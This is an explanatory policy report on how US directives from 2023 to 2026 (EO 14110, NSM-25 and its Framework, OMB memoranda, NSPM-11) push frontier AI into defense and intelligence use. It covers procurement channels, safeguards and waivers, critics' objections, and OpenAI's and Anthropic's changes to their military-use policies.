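# US directives on adopting frontier AI for national security, and their effect on AI labs

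## How a presidential directive reaches an AI company

Between October 2024 and December 2025, two US administrations directed military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most capable AI models that private companies sell. President Joe Biden issued the first directive, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. President Donald Trump followed with the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), several executive orders and new rules on agencies' use of AI. In June 2026 he replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). These directives cover frontier AI models, which are general-purpose systems near the best performance of their day. The few companies that develop them, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are known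 as labs.

During the same period, several labs loosened their rules on military use and signed contracts with the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025). The directives may have prompted these changes, or they may have followed a shift that had already begun. Judging which is more likely requires knowing how directives reach labs. A president's directive is addressed to officials, and it affects a lab only through the guidance, contracts and security approvals that follow.

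### Four kinds of directive

An executive order is a signed instruction from the president, usually to officials of the executive branch. *Executive Orders* (2021), a primer by Richards for the Congressional Research Service, explains that an order has legal effect only if the president draws on the powers in Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. Such orders mostly affect private people and companies indirectly, through what officials then do.

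A national security memorandum (NSM) is a presidential order to agencies on national security policy, and it carries the same legal weight as an executive order. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) concluded that a directive's legal effect depends on its substance rather than its title, and that it stays in force under the next president until that president acts. The titles change with each administration, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Presidential Directives* (2019), which is why Biden's document is an NSM and Trump's is a national security presidential memorandum (NSPM). Many national security directives stay classified for years or decades. NSM-25 has a classified annex, and Trump ordered one for NSPM-11, so anyone tracing the influence of these documents has an incomplete record.

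One level down, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, issues memoranda that bind federal agencies. The director signs them, and they are numbered by fiscal year (M-24-10, M-25-21). *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) set the Trump administration's rules for how agencies use AI. It states that the rules govern only agencies' own use and create no obligations for the public. OMB had explained the legal basis for such rules a year earlier in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a reply to public comments on M-24-10. It cited two statutes on AI in government and its older authority over federal information technology. Some commenters wanted agencies' budgets to depend on compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that.

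An action plan is the least binding of the four. Trump's July 2025 plan lists its proposals under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". Breaking Defense, a trade news site, counted about 19 that name the Department of Defense and noted that they are only recommendations. A recommendation takes effect when an official with the necessary authority acts on it.

The instruments often work in sequence. Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025, gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise two Biden-era AI memoranda. Its director, Russell Vought, signed the replacements 70 days after the order.

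None of these documents orders a company to sell anything. The closest to a command to industry was Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Secretary to require developers of very large models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. A lab could comply fully without ever taking a government customer. Biden could impose the requirement on private firms because he relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president certain powers over industry for national defense.

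None of the directives appropriates money. Both memoranda and both executive orders end with the same two clauses. One makes implementation "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the other denies anyone a right to enforce the directive in court. An agency can therefore spend on AI only what Congress has provided, and a lab cannot use the directive to sue an agency that fails to buy AI. Congress can also deny funds for carrying out a directive. Richards cited appropriations laws that did this for particular parts of executive orders.

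### The exemption for national security systems

The rules for a purchase depend on whether the AI will be part of a national security system, a category of government information system defined in federal law. According to the definition, which NIST, the federal standards agency, reproduces in its glossary, a system qualifies if it involves intelligence activities, national security cryptology, command and control of military forces or equipment integral to a weapon, or if it is critical to carrying out military or intelligence missions directly. Routine business systems, such as payroll, finance and logistics, do not count as critical. A system also qualifies if it holds information that the government has formally classified. The definition includes systems that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf, so a lab's own hosted service can fall inside it.

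The same model can therefore come under two sets of rules within one department. A Pentagon personnel office that uses a chatbot to summarize job applications on an ordinary network has to follow the OMB memoranda, but an intelligence analyst who uses that chatbot on a classified network does not have to.

Public commenters noticed this gap when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) consulted on a draft of M-24-10 in late 2023. Some called the definition of a national security system too broad and feared that agencies would use a trivial national security purpose to shield AI in law enforcement or immigration. Others asked about systems that serve both civilian and intelligence users, and some wanted no carve-out for the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies. OMB answered in March 2024 that it could not remove the exclusion, because Section 10.1(i) of Executive Order 14110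 barred its guidance from covering AI used as a component of a national security system. The order left that subject to a separate national security memorandum, the future NSM-25. OMB added that federal law limits which systems an agency may label this way, and that systems with the label face separate, stringent cybersecurity controls.

The answer is legally sound, but it attributes the exclusion to a choice Biden made. The statutory limits OMB cited were narrower. The Advancing American AI Act does not cover the intelligence agencies, and its requirement to publish an inventory of AI uses does not apply to the Department of Defense. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but Vought kept the exclusion in M-25-21. A footnote refers agencies to other policies, including the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy, the intelligence agencies' ethics principles and the Pentagon directive on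 autonomous weapons. The detailed civilian rules therefore do not cover the uses that make defense work controversial inside a lab.

### From directive to deployment

A directive first leads agencies to revise their procurement procedures. In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to revise theirs so that they could quickly bring in advanced models from several vendors. On the civilian side, Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave agencies 270 days to align their procurement procedures with the memorandum. That memorandum, M-25-22, does not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems, but it describes the ordinary procurement sequence in detail.

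Next, the agency has to state a requirement. Under M-25-22, it assembles a team from across its offices to list the likely uses of the AI and judge whether any are high-impact. A use is high-impact, and needs extra safeguards, if the AI's output would be a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights, safety or security. The agency then surveys the market and, where appropriate, seeks out companies that have never considered working with the government. Vought encouraged agencies to describe the result they want and leave the method open, which suits a lab that already has a finished product and does not want to build a custom one.

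The agency then publishes a solicitation, tests the competing products as far as practicable and negotiates a contract. The terms cover data ownership, the agency's right to keep testing the system and how easily the agency can switch vendors. They must also bar the vendor from training commercial models on the agency's non-public data without explicit consent. M-25-22 applies to solicitations issued at least 180 days after its date of April 3, 2025, so it does not cover contracts put out to bid that summer until the agency renews or extends them.

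The Department of Defense has a more flexible route, the "other transaction" agreement. The GAO, Congress's auditor, explains in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) that these agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard purchasing rules. Contracting officials instead write the terms they think necessary to protect the government, which the GAO says may attract companies that would otherwise stay away. According to the National Law Review's *Other Transactions*, the Defense Secretary made these agreements a default choice in March 2025 for purchases under the department's fast-track process for software.

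The Pentagon was already using prototype agreements on a large scale before Biden signed NSM-25. The GAO put its commitments under them at over $16 billion in fiscal 2024, which ended some weeks before the signing. It is unclear how much of that led to lasting use, because the Pentagon reported $2 billion in production agreements of the same type but did not systematically track the standard production contracts that grew out of prototypes. A prototype award to a lab is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wanted to try a model, but much weaker evidence that it adopted one.

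After a contract is signed, an agency official must still grant an authorization to operate, a formal acceptance of the system's security, before users can have access to the model. For cloud services, a government-wide program called FedRAMP shortens this work by applying one standard assessment, and each agency can use the results to check a vendor's security claims. The Office of Management and Budget deliberately separated FedRAMP from its AI rules. FedRAMP covers security controls that apply broadly, while the AI rules depend on how a particular agency uses the system, so the same text summarizer may need quite different testing in two offices.

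Once it has authorization, an agency can deploy the model on an unclassified network. Deploying it on a classified network takes longer. These networks are closed to the public internet, so the model has to run on equipment inside them. Any system that holds classified information is also by definition a national security system, with stricter controls. A lab may therefore sign and announce a contract well before any analyst can use its model on classified material.

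### Contract figures and usage policies

The headline number for a government contract is often its ceiling, the most that the government may spend under it. The ceiling can be far higher than the obligation, which is the budget term for the amount the government has legally committed to pay. Under a hypothetical contract with a ceiling of $100 million and an obligation of $2 million at signing, the agency could stop after the first $2 million. The GAO's $16 billion is a total of obligations, so it is not comparable to a total of ceilings.

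A lab's usage policy, its own rules on what customers may do with its models, is part of the same negotiation. Ordinary customers accept the policy along with the terms of service. A government buyer may do the same, ask for exceptions, or insist on its own wording. An other transaction agreement leaves the most room for bargaining because officials draft the terms case by case. The policy binds the agency only to the extent that the signed agreement includes it. But a lab also has technical control. It trains the model, decides how readily the model refuses requests, issues updates and, if it hosts the service, can switch it off. In NSPM-11, Trump sought to remove that control. Agencies must ensure, by contract clauses or other means, that no company can block the use of a system that missions depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and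 approval.

### Four ways a directive could pull a lab toward defense

If a lab takes on defense work some months after a president signs a directive, the timing is only weak evidence that the directive caused the decision. Rivals, investors or its executives' own views about China might have led the lab to do so anyway. A directive could have influenced the lab by raising expected revenue, making defense work easier to enter, giving that work public legitimacy or creating fear of a political penalty, and each of these would produce different evidence.

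The simplest explanation for how a directive influences a lab is revenue. A directive can serve as a demand signal, a public sign that the government intends to buy, even without a contract. A lab that responded to the signal would then start spending on government sales, for example by hiring staff with security clearances or building a version of its model for classified networks, and its forecasts would include an estimate of the revenue. Government purchase commitments that were tiny compared with the lab's commercial sales would be evidence against this explanation, though not conclusive, because companies sometimes sell at a loss to win a large customer. Stronger evidence against it would be that the lab had made the same investments before the signal.

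Directives may also make it easier for a lab to start selling to the government. A newcomer faces purchasing rules, security reviews and legal bills that an established contractor dealt with long ago. Demonstrating this effect requires identifying the barrier, showing that the directive lowered it, and showing that the lab entered at that point. The effect should be strongest for labs with no government business and slight for a lab that already reached agencies through a cloud company with the right approvals. A lab's signing of an other transaction agreement in 2025 is not by itself evidence of a presidential directive's influence, because the Pentagon used these agreements on a large scale before NSM-25, and the March 2025 instruction to prefer them for software came from the Defense Secretary.

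A directive can also make military work seem more legitimate, though this effect is harder to observe. Lab leaders who want military customers may have employees who object, and a president can give those leaders an argument to use. In NSM-25, Biden warned that the United States risked losing ground to strategic competitors unless the government worked with industry to use AI for national security, and he paired the warning with commitments on civil liberties and human rights. If that argument mattered, executives should have cited it when they relaxed their usage policies. Internal messages would be better evidence of this than press releases, since a company can always quote a president in support of something it had already decided. This channel doesn't require money, so it could operate before any contract existed.

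Fear of a penalty could also produce the same contracts. The government can cancel a lab's business or steer it to rivals, so a lab might accept defense work, or soften its terms, to avoid being singled out. The best evidence would be a dated threat followed by a concession that the lab had earlier refused, while a lab with less to lose continued to refuse. The absence of threats would be inconclusive, because a company that gives way early may never receive one. In NSPM-11, Trump directed agencies to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including work they do as subcontractors. That penalty dates from June 2026, so it cannot explain what a lab did in 2024 unless someone at the lab anticipated such a penalty and left a record of it.

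## October 2023 to October 2024: Biden's orders and the national security memorandum

The memorandum that Biden signed on October 24, 2024, originated in Section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, issued a year earlier. That section directed the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the deputy chief of staff for policy, Bruce Reed, to consult the agencies and submit a draft within 270 days, by July 26, 2024. Biden signed the final version 90 days after that date, but the deadline applied only to the draft, so the gap does not prove that they missed it.

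Biden wanted the draft to guide the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies on "the continued adoption of AI capabilities". It had to set risk controls for uses that might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, in some contexts, foreigners. It also had to address adversaries' use of AI.

The word "continued" was accurate, because in section 4.3 of the same order Biden gave the Defense Secretary 180 days to complete a pilot project that used AI to find and repair weaknesses in national security systems. His example of suitable AI was large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The deadline fell in late April 2024, so the White House was pushing the Pentagon to try this kind of product at least six months before it issued NSM-25 in October 2024.

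### The civilian rules on use and purchasing

While Sullivan and Reed worked on the draft, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote the rules for AI outside national security systems. Its director, Young (2024), set the rules on agency use of AI in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), dated March 28, 2024.

Young focused on AI that affects people's rights or safety. For each use, an agency had to consider whether the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action. An appendix listed purposes she presumed to be risky. Only the agency's chief AI officer could set that presumption aside, and only after a documented risk assessment of the particular system. Every agency had to fill that post within 60 days.

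For uses in these categories, agencies had until December 1, 2024, to adopt minimum practices or stop using the AI. An agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in conditions close to real use, and then have someone who had not worked on the system review the results. After deployment, the agency had to keep monitoring the system and repeat the human review at least once a year. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use it.

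Such testing is harder with commercial models because a lab does not normally hand over its code, model or training data. In that case, Young allowed agencies to query the model and study its answers, or to give the vendor test data and collect the results. A lab could therefore sell to a civilian agency without revealing how it had built its product.

M-24-10's exemptions for security agencies went beyond national security systems. Intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices, although Young encouraged them to. The Department of Defense had to follow them for systems that were not national security systems, but it had to report only aggregate figures instead of an inventory. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, welcomed M-24-10's presumption that a broad range of AI uses were risky, but objected that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement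 "significantly undercut the memorandum's protections".

*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), or M-24-18, told agencies how to buy AI that would satisfy M-24-10. Young signed it on September 24, and the administration released it on October 3, three weeks before NSM-25. The White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024) presented the memo as a use of the government's buying power. The government buys over $750 billion of goods and services a year, and in 2023 it bought more than $100 billion of information technology. These figures cover far more than AI, so they indicate how large a customer the government could become but are of little help in estimating what it was spending on models.

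M-24-18 dealt at length with vendor lock-in, where a customer finds it very hard to leave a supplier. Young wanted agencies to consider from the start whether a product would work with other companies' systems. She also told them to negotiate for enough information to check a vendor's claims. The memo exempted common commercial products with AI inside them. An ordinary word processor that corrects spelling did not count as an AI purchase, but one bought mainly for its AI functions probably did. By that test, the rules would cover a lab's chatbot.

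The timing limited what M-24-18 could do under Biden. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to bring contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into compliance. For all other AI contracts, the rules applied only to solicitations issued at least 180 days after signing, on or after March 23, 2025, when Biden had already left office. Young also excluded the intelligence agencies and any AI bought for a national security system. For a lab interested in defense work, the two civilian memoranda mattered mainly for the Pentagon's office software, and terms for other defense work had to come from the national security memorandum.

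### Frontier models and the purchasing clauses of NSM-25

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), the fact sheet for NSM-25, described the memorandum as a way to "galvanize federal government adoption of AI" for national security. In the text the White House released, Biden started from the fact that private companies held most of the computing power and expertise behind recent advances. He then said that a shared general-purpose system might in future do many jobs better than the separate custom-built tools agencies had been using for each one. That view favored the labs over traditional defense contractors, whose business had been custom-built tools.

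Under section 7, a model counts as a frontier model if its performance is close to the best results on widely accepted public benchmarks, or on similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall capability. This definition is relative, whereas Executive Order 14110 used a fixed quantity of computing for its reporting requirement. A model can therefore stop qualifying from one year to the next because competitors improve, even if the model itself hasn't changed. The definition doesn't name any company, and a model can qualify whether its developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or keeps them private. Very few companies could meet the test in 2024, so an agency that wanted frontier models had to deal with one of them or with a reseller.

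In section 4.1, on purchasing, Biden wrote that the government needed to become more accessible to AI companies with little experience of working with it. The Department of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence had 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI for their own agencies and for national security systems. Within 210 days, the group had to send written proposals to the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, the body that maintains the government's standard purchasing rules.

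Biden said the proposals should simplify the process so that companies "without experienced contracting teams" could compete meaningfully, and speed up purchases while keeping checks on safety. The group also had to look for objective measures of safety and security, give weight to vendors' technical ability when comparing offers, and make it easier for several agencies to share one AI system. Sharing could matter as much to a lab as simpler paperwork, because a single sale might then reach many agencies.

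The working group could only recommend changes, and the council had only to "consider proposing" amendments, so section 4.1 fell well short of an order to buy. Even if the regulation were amended, each agency would still have to decide what it needed and find the money. Changes to the standard purchasing rules would also not affect the "other transaction" agreements that the Pentagon was already using, a limit the text does not mention. If a lab later entered defense work through one of these agreements, the reform in section 4.1 would not be the reason.

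Two other instructions had no deadline but could take effect sooner. Biden told the Department of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence to keep in regular contact with AI companies, defense companies and investors to learn early about useful new products. He also told every agency with AI on a national security system to speed up the approval of AI for those systems, within the law. Slow approval was a real obstacle, but the instruction set no target, such as a maximum number of days for a decision, that outsiders could use to judge whether agencies had complied.

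Several provisions offered the labs help without asking them to sell anything. Biden directed officials to look for ways to speed up visas for skilled foreign workers and permits for AI data centers. He made foreign spying on American AI developers a higher intelligence priority, and the fact sheet promised the companies timely warnings about such threats. A lab could therefore welcome the memorandum for reasons unrelated to military sales, which makes public praise for it weak evidence about a lab's interest in defense customers. (The labs' reactions belong to the account of what they changed before and after the memorandum.)

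### Voluntary tests and classified tests

In section 3.3 of the memorandum, Biden made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the government's first point of contact for private AI developers. The institute was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before and after public release. Within 180 days, if companies cooperated, it had to seek preliminary tests of at least two models before release. The tests would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with making biological or chemical weapons, and whether it could act maliciously without human direction. The institute would then share its findings with the developer and suggest remedies.

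Other agencies had to build the ability to run classified tests. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and helps protect government networks, had 120 days to develop rapid testing of models' capacity for offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department, which looks after the nuclear weapons stockpile, had 120 days to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. This included creating the technical and legal means to move companies' proprietary models quickly and securely into facilities that could run classified tests. The department had 180 days to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model, and had to finish within 30 days of receiving the model at a suitable classification level.

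These tests could have made later sales easier. To test a model in a classified facility, a lab must work out how to transfer it, protect it and deal with officials who hold clearances. A classified sale requires much of the same work. This is an inference, since Biden presented testing as a safety measure. The text also separates testing from purchasing. The agency that wanted to use a model remained responsible for judging whether it suited the government's own national security uses, and the AI Safety Institute had no role in that judgment.

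On a background press call the evening before the memorandum's release, a reporter asked the White House whether it would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments binding. A senior official answered that Congress was discussing proposals for regulation and that the memorandum concentrated on the government's commitments about its own use of AI.

### Prohibited and high-impact uses in the Framework

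Those commitments are in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), a companion document that Biden ordered in section 4.2 and released on the same day. It was the counterpart to M-24-10 for AI that forms part of a national security system. Together, the two documents were meant to cover every federal use of AI from then on, but a small gap remained on paper. An intelligence agency's unclassified payroll software is not a national security system, so the Framework did not cover it, and M-24-10 exempted intelligence agencies from its safeguards.

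The Framework begins with uses of AI that it prohibits under all circumstances. Under the best-known prohibition, agencies may not remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because it covers "informing," the rule applies to the information that reaches the president beforehand as well as to the launch order. The rule still allows AI in warning or planning systems, provided that a human stays involved in each critical action.

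Agencies also may not use AI to track people solely because they exercise constitutional rights, such as free speech or assembly. They may not use biometric data alone to infer someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity. AI may not make the final decision on a person's immigration status.

Several other prohibitions contain conditions that considerably narrow them. Agencies may not use AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech or to "unlawfully" disadvantage someone because of race, sex or religion, but unlawful conduct was already prohibited before the Framework. They may not infer a person's emotions from data about that person unless they have "a lawful and justified reason". They may rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff.

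A second category, high-impact uses, is allowed with safeguards. The test is again whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision, and the relevant risks include harm to international norms and democratic values. The Framework lists activities presumed to be high-impact, such as labeling someone a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their liberty, or identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action. It also lists work on dangerous biological, chemical or nuclear materials, and malicious software that can spread or rewrite itself without human oversight. Department heads can add to the list, and must publish their additions unless they need a classified annex.

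The rule on intelligence reports shows how the two categories apply to a product like a chatbot. An agency is prohibited from circulating a finished assessment written entirely by a language model without telling readers how it was produced. With a clear warning, the agency may circulate the assessment, but the use is presumed to be high-impact and needs the full set of safeguards. The presumption does not apply if an analyst uses the model only to summarize background reading and writes the assessment independently. An agency could therefore start using a lab's model for routine office work with few extra obligations.

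A separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy. The Framework only refers to that directive and contains very few detailed rules of its own on AI in weapons.

### Safeguards, inventories and waivers

Before using high-impact AI, an agency must assess the system's purpose, benefits and risks, and consider whether another method would do the job better. It must also test the system in a realistic setting and look for harmful bias. It must train operators in how the system can fail and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. A named person must be accountable for decisions that rely on the AI, and staff must have a way to report unsafe or prohibited uses.

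These safeguards resemble M-24-10's but are looser in places. The civilian rules make an independent evaluation compulsory, but the Framework calls for one "to the extent practicable". Its requirements for documenting the data behind a commercial model are also lighter. The agency should document the data's general origin and quality as far as it can, and get enough descriptive information from the company if it cannot see the data. That made it easier for labs to supply classified users without opening their training data to inspection.

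Each year, agencies must inventory their high-impact uses, including the risks and how they manage them, and send the inventory to the national security adviser. Civilian agencies, by contrast, had to post a public version of theirs online.

A chief AI officer can waive one or more safeguards for a particular system. The officer must first consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officials or other relevant officials, and then find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, seriously obstruct critical operations, or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. A waiver lasts up to a year and is renewable. The national security adviser must be told within three days, whereas M-24-10 gave civilian agencies 30 days to tell OMB. But the public would learn only the total number of waivers for national security systems and how many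 were still active, while civilian agencies had to publish a summary and justification of each waiver where the law allowed.

### Whether clear limits speed adoption

Sullivan announced the memorandum on October 24 at the National Defense University in Washington, to military and intelligence professionals who would have to carry it out. He worried most about slow deployment, and said the United States could have the best models and still lose its advantage if rivals were faster to use theirs. He wanted agencies to use the most advanced systems just after their developers finished them, as many private companies were doing. He also said it should be easier for agencies to work with "non-traditional vendors", among which he named leading AI companies and cloud providers.

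He then argued that safeguards would help with this. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said, meaning that officials who doubt whether a system is safe or reliable will be slow to try it. He compared AI safeguards to the safety standards on early railroads, which gave operators the confidence to run trains faster. The officials on the press call said they had seen agencies experiment less when it was unclear what was legally allowed, and they expected the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses to encourage experiments by making that clear.

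This makes sense because an official may be blamed for approving a risky system that goes wrong, but is rarely blamed for a delay. A written rule gives that official some protection. It may also reassure a lab whose employees worry about where their model will be used.

However, neither Sullivan nor the officials offered figures or a named case from an agency, and the railroad example is an analogy. Their argument also supports clear rules more than strict ones. If uncertainty holds agencies back, a short permissive rule would remove it just as well as a long cautious one, with less paperwork. Some of the Framework's limits do not reduce uncertainty much. An official who reads that AI must not "unlawfully" burden free speech still needs a lawyer to say what is unlawful. The safeguards also take time, since each high-impact system needs an assessment and tests before use.

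The claim could have been tested by comparing how quickly agencies adopted AI before and after they applied the new safeguards, but Biden's term ended too soon. Agencies had 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to begin following the Framework's practices, and he left office before that deadline. The speeches do show that Sullivan and his colleagues regarded safeguards as part of a plan to use more AI, and that they did not write the Framework mainly to restrain the military.

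### Objections over errors, personal data and secrecy

The week the memorandum appeared, researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, questioned whether the products were ready. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argued that policy debates about these models had become too narrow. Officials and experts talked mostly about whether AI might help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and paid too little attention to military uses already under way in intelligence, surveillance and the selection of targets.

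Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* (2024) reported researchers' warning that commercial tools would make innocent civilians more likely to be targeted because of bad data, and that adversaries could easily manipulate the tools. The AI Now Institute's *Meta says it's making its Llama models available for US national security* (2024) summarized the researchers' other concerns, which were that models contain personal data an adversary could extract and use as a weapon, and that there is no remedy for the models' biases or tendency to invent facts. The researchers recommended that the military build its own models, isolated from commercial ones. That recommendation was incompatible with NSM-25's central premise that agencies should use what the labs already sell.

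Patrick Tucker of Defense One put the paper's findings to the officials on the press call. He asked about high rates of false positives (cases where a system wrongly reports a match or a threat), about invented answers, and about training data that might come from brokers who sell Americans' personal information.

The officials said that agencies must accredit systems before using them for a mission, and that for now they were running pilots and experiments to expose problems. They promised to update the Framework as difficulties arose, and said that a group of government lawyers was working on new legal questions. One official pointed to the classified testing that Biden had ordered the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department to do.

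The reply about pilots was reasonable, because a trial on a low-risk task can show how often a model goes wrong. The reply about classified testing was much weaker. Those tests check whether someone could misuse a model for a cyberattack or a nuclear weapon. They don't measure how often the same model would mistake a civilian for a fighter. Under the Framework's own testing requirement, the agency that wants to use the model has to measure that. In this respect, section 3.3 supports the complaint in *Mind the Gap* about where official attention went.

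Tucker had asked about personal data in the tools that American agencies would use, but an official replied by describing the administration's steps to stop foreign adversaries from buying Americans' data from brokers. Section 4.1 of the memorandum addresses Tucker's question more directly. In it, Biden told the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to review their policies on models trained on personal information about Americans, including information available for sale, though the instruction set no limit on buying such models.

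Another reporter, Katrina Manson, raised Maven, a Pentagon program whose AI was already helping US forces choose targets in the Middle East. She asked whether the administration would consider a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The officials mentioned the Framework, Directive 3000.09 and a political declaration on military AI that about 60 countries had joined, but did not say whether they would consider a ban.

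Civil liberties groups worried instead that nobody outside the agencies could check whether they followed the rules. In a July 2024 letter to Sullivan and Reed, published by the Brennan Center (2024), organizations and individuals called M-24-10 important progress but complained that little was known about the AI already in use, despite official promises of transparency. On the day the final text was released, Miller (2024) reported in *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* that the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology thought it did not go far enough and relied too heavily on agencies to police themselves.

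The Framework's text supports that criticism. It requires chief AI officers to promote AI within their agencies and to the public, remove obstacles to its use, oversee compliance with the safeguards, and decide on waivers. They or their appointees chair the agency's AI governance board, and the Framework suggests the chief AI officer as a possible independent evaluator. An officer under pressure to show rapid adoption would have considerable power over the rules that might slow it.

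There were some checks on that power. Civil liberties officials had to report on their oversight of AI at least once a year, in public as far as secrecy allowed. Staff could report misuse, and agencies had to protect those who did. Waivers also reached the national security adviser quickly, which made them harder to hide from the White House. But all these checks operated within the executive branch, and the Framework gave outsiders no right to enforce it in court. Its strength therefore depended on whether the president and his appointees wanted it to work.

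### The deadlines and the money

Biden left office on January 20, 2025, 88 days after he signed NSM-25 on October 24. Only two of the dated tasks in the memorandum's unclassified text were due by then. There was a 30-day deadline for the procurement working group, and the chief AI officers of the main security agencies had 45 days to form a group to coordinate their policies. The 90-day tasks were due two days after he left office.

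| Day | Date | Main tasks due under NSM-25 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | November 23, 2024 | Set up the working group on buying AI |
| 45 | December 8, 2024 | Form the coordination group of chief AI officers |
| 88 | January 20, 2025 | *Biden leaves office* |
| 90 | January 22, 2025 | Review intelligence priorities; discuss faster visas; create a committee on AI talent |
| 120 | February 21, 2025 | Develop classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks |
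| 150 | March 23, 2025 | Issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI on national security systems |
| 180 | April 22, 2025 | Seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models; issue each department's guidance on AI |
| 210 | May 22, 2025 | Send proposals for simpler purchasing to the regulatory council |
| 270 | July 21, 2025 | Report to the president on all tasks |
| 365 | October 24, 2025 | Report on how well agencies' AI systems work together |
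| 540 | April 17, 2026 | Develop guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

The Framework gave agencies without a chief AI officer or an AI governance board 60 days, until December 23, 2024, to put them in place, so this deadline also fell within Biden's term. All the early work consisted of appointing people and forming committees. Neither document required agencies to buy a model or change a purchasing rule by January 20, 2025.

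Agencies could act before their deadlines, and the instructions without dates applied at once. The classified annex may have contained earlier tasks, although officials said on the press call that it dealt mainly with threats from adversaries. Even so, a lab that changed its policy or sought defense customers before January 20, 2025, was probably not responding to simpler purchasing under NSM-25, because the proposals for that were not due until May. It might have been responding to expected future sales, or to the public approval that the president's signature gave to such work.

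The Trump administration inherited the later deadlines. After revoking Executive Order 14110, Trump ordered a review of everything officials had done under it (Federal Register, 2025), but NSM-25 remained in place until June 2026.

Funding was also uncertain because the memorandum depended on appropriations. In his speech, Sullivan said that federal funding for research outside defense had fallen significantly that fiscal year, and that he wanted to work with Congress to fund the memorandum's requirements. He reported "strong bipartisan signals of support". Until Congress provided the money, an agency that wanted a frontier model had to pay for it from its existing budget.

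## January 2024 to January 2025: what the labs changed before and after the memorandum

Two of the leading labs changed their rules to allow some national security work before Biden signed NSM-25 on October 24, 2024. OpenAI dropped its explicit ban on military uses in January 2024, and Anthropic announced exceptions to its rules for selected government agencies that June. The memorandum cannot have caused either change, but the labs might have acted in expectation of it, because Biden had publicly ordered officials to draft it in October 2023.

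Three more announcements came in the six weeks after the signing. Meta opened its Llama models to defense users, Anthropic began offering Claude to defense agencies through two established contractors, and OpenAI joined the weapons maker Anduril to work on defenses against drones.

### OpenAI removes the words "military and warfare"

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including weapons development and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) compared that wording with the new policy, which prohibited users from harming themselves or others, gave developing or using weapons as an example, and no longer mentioned military uses. An army clerk who drafted a routine letter with ChatGPT was arguably breaking the old rules, but the new ones allowed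 this unless the letter helped to harm someone.

OpenAI made the change without announcing it, during a larger rewrite of the page that it described as an effort to be clearer and more readable. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that people could easily remember, and declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Felix later explained by email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Verdict, a technology news site, a spokesperson said that OpenAI was already working with DARPA to help secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed this.

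So OpenAI already had a Pentagon partner when it changed the policy, and was at least partly bringing its rules into line with what it was doing. But the DARPA project doesn't explain the whole change, because OpenAI could have made a narrow exception for cyber defense and kept the rest of the ban.

Heidy Khlaaf, who later co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, told The Intercept that OpenAI's new wording emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law, and pointed out that much weapons development and warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the shift from "military" to "weapons" left OpenAI room to support military operations, as long as its product was not itself a weapon in a narrow sense. The deal OpenAI made with Anduril eleven months later fit her reading.

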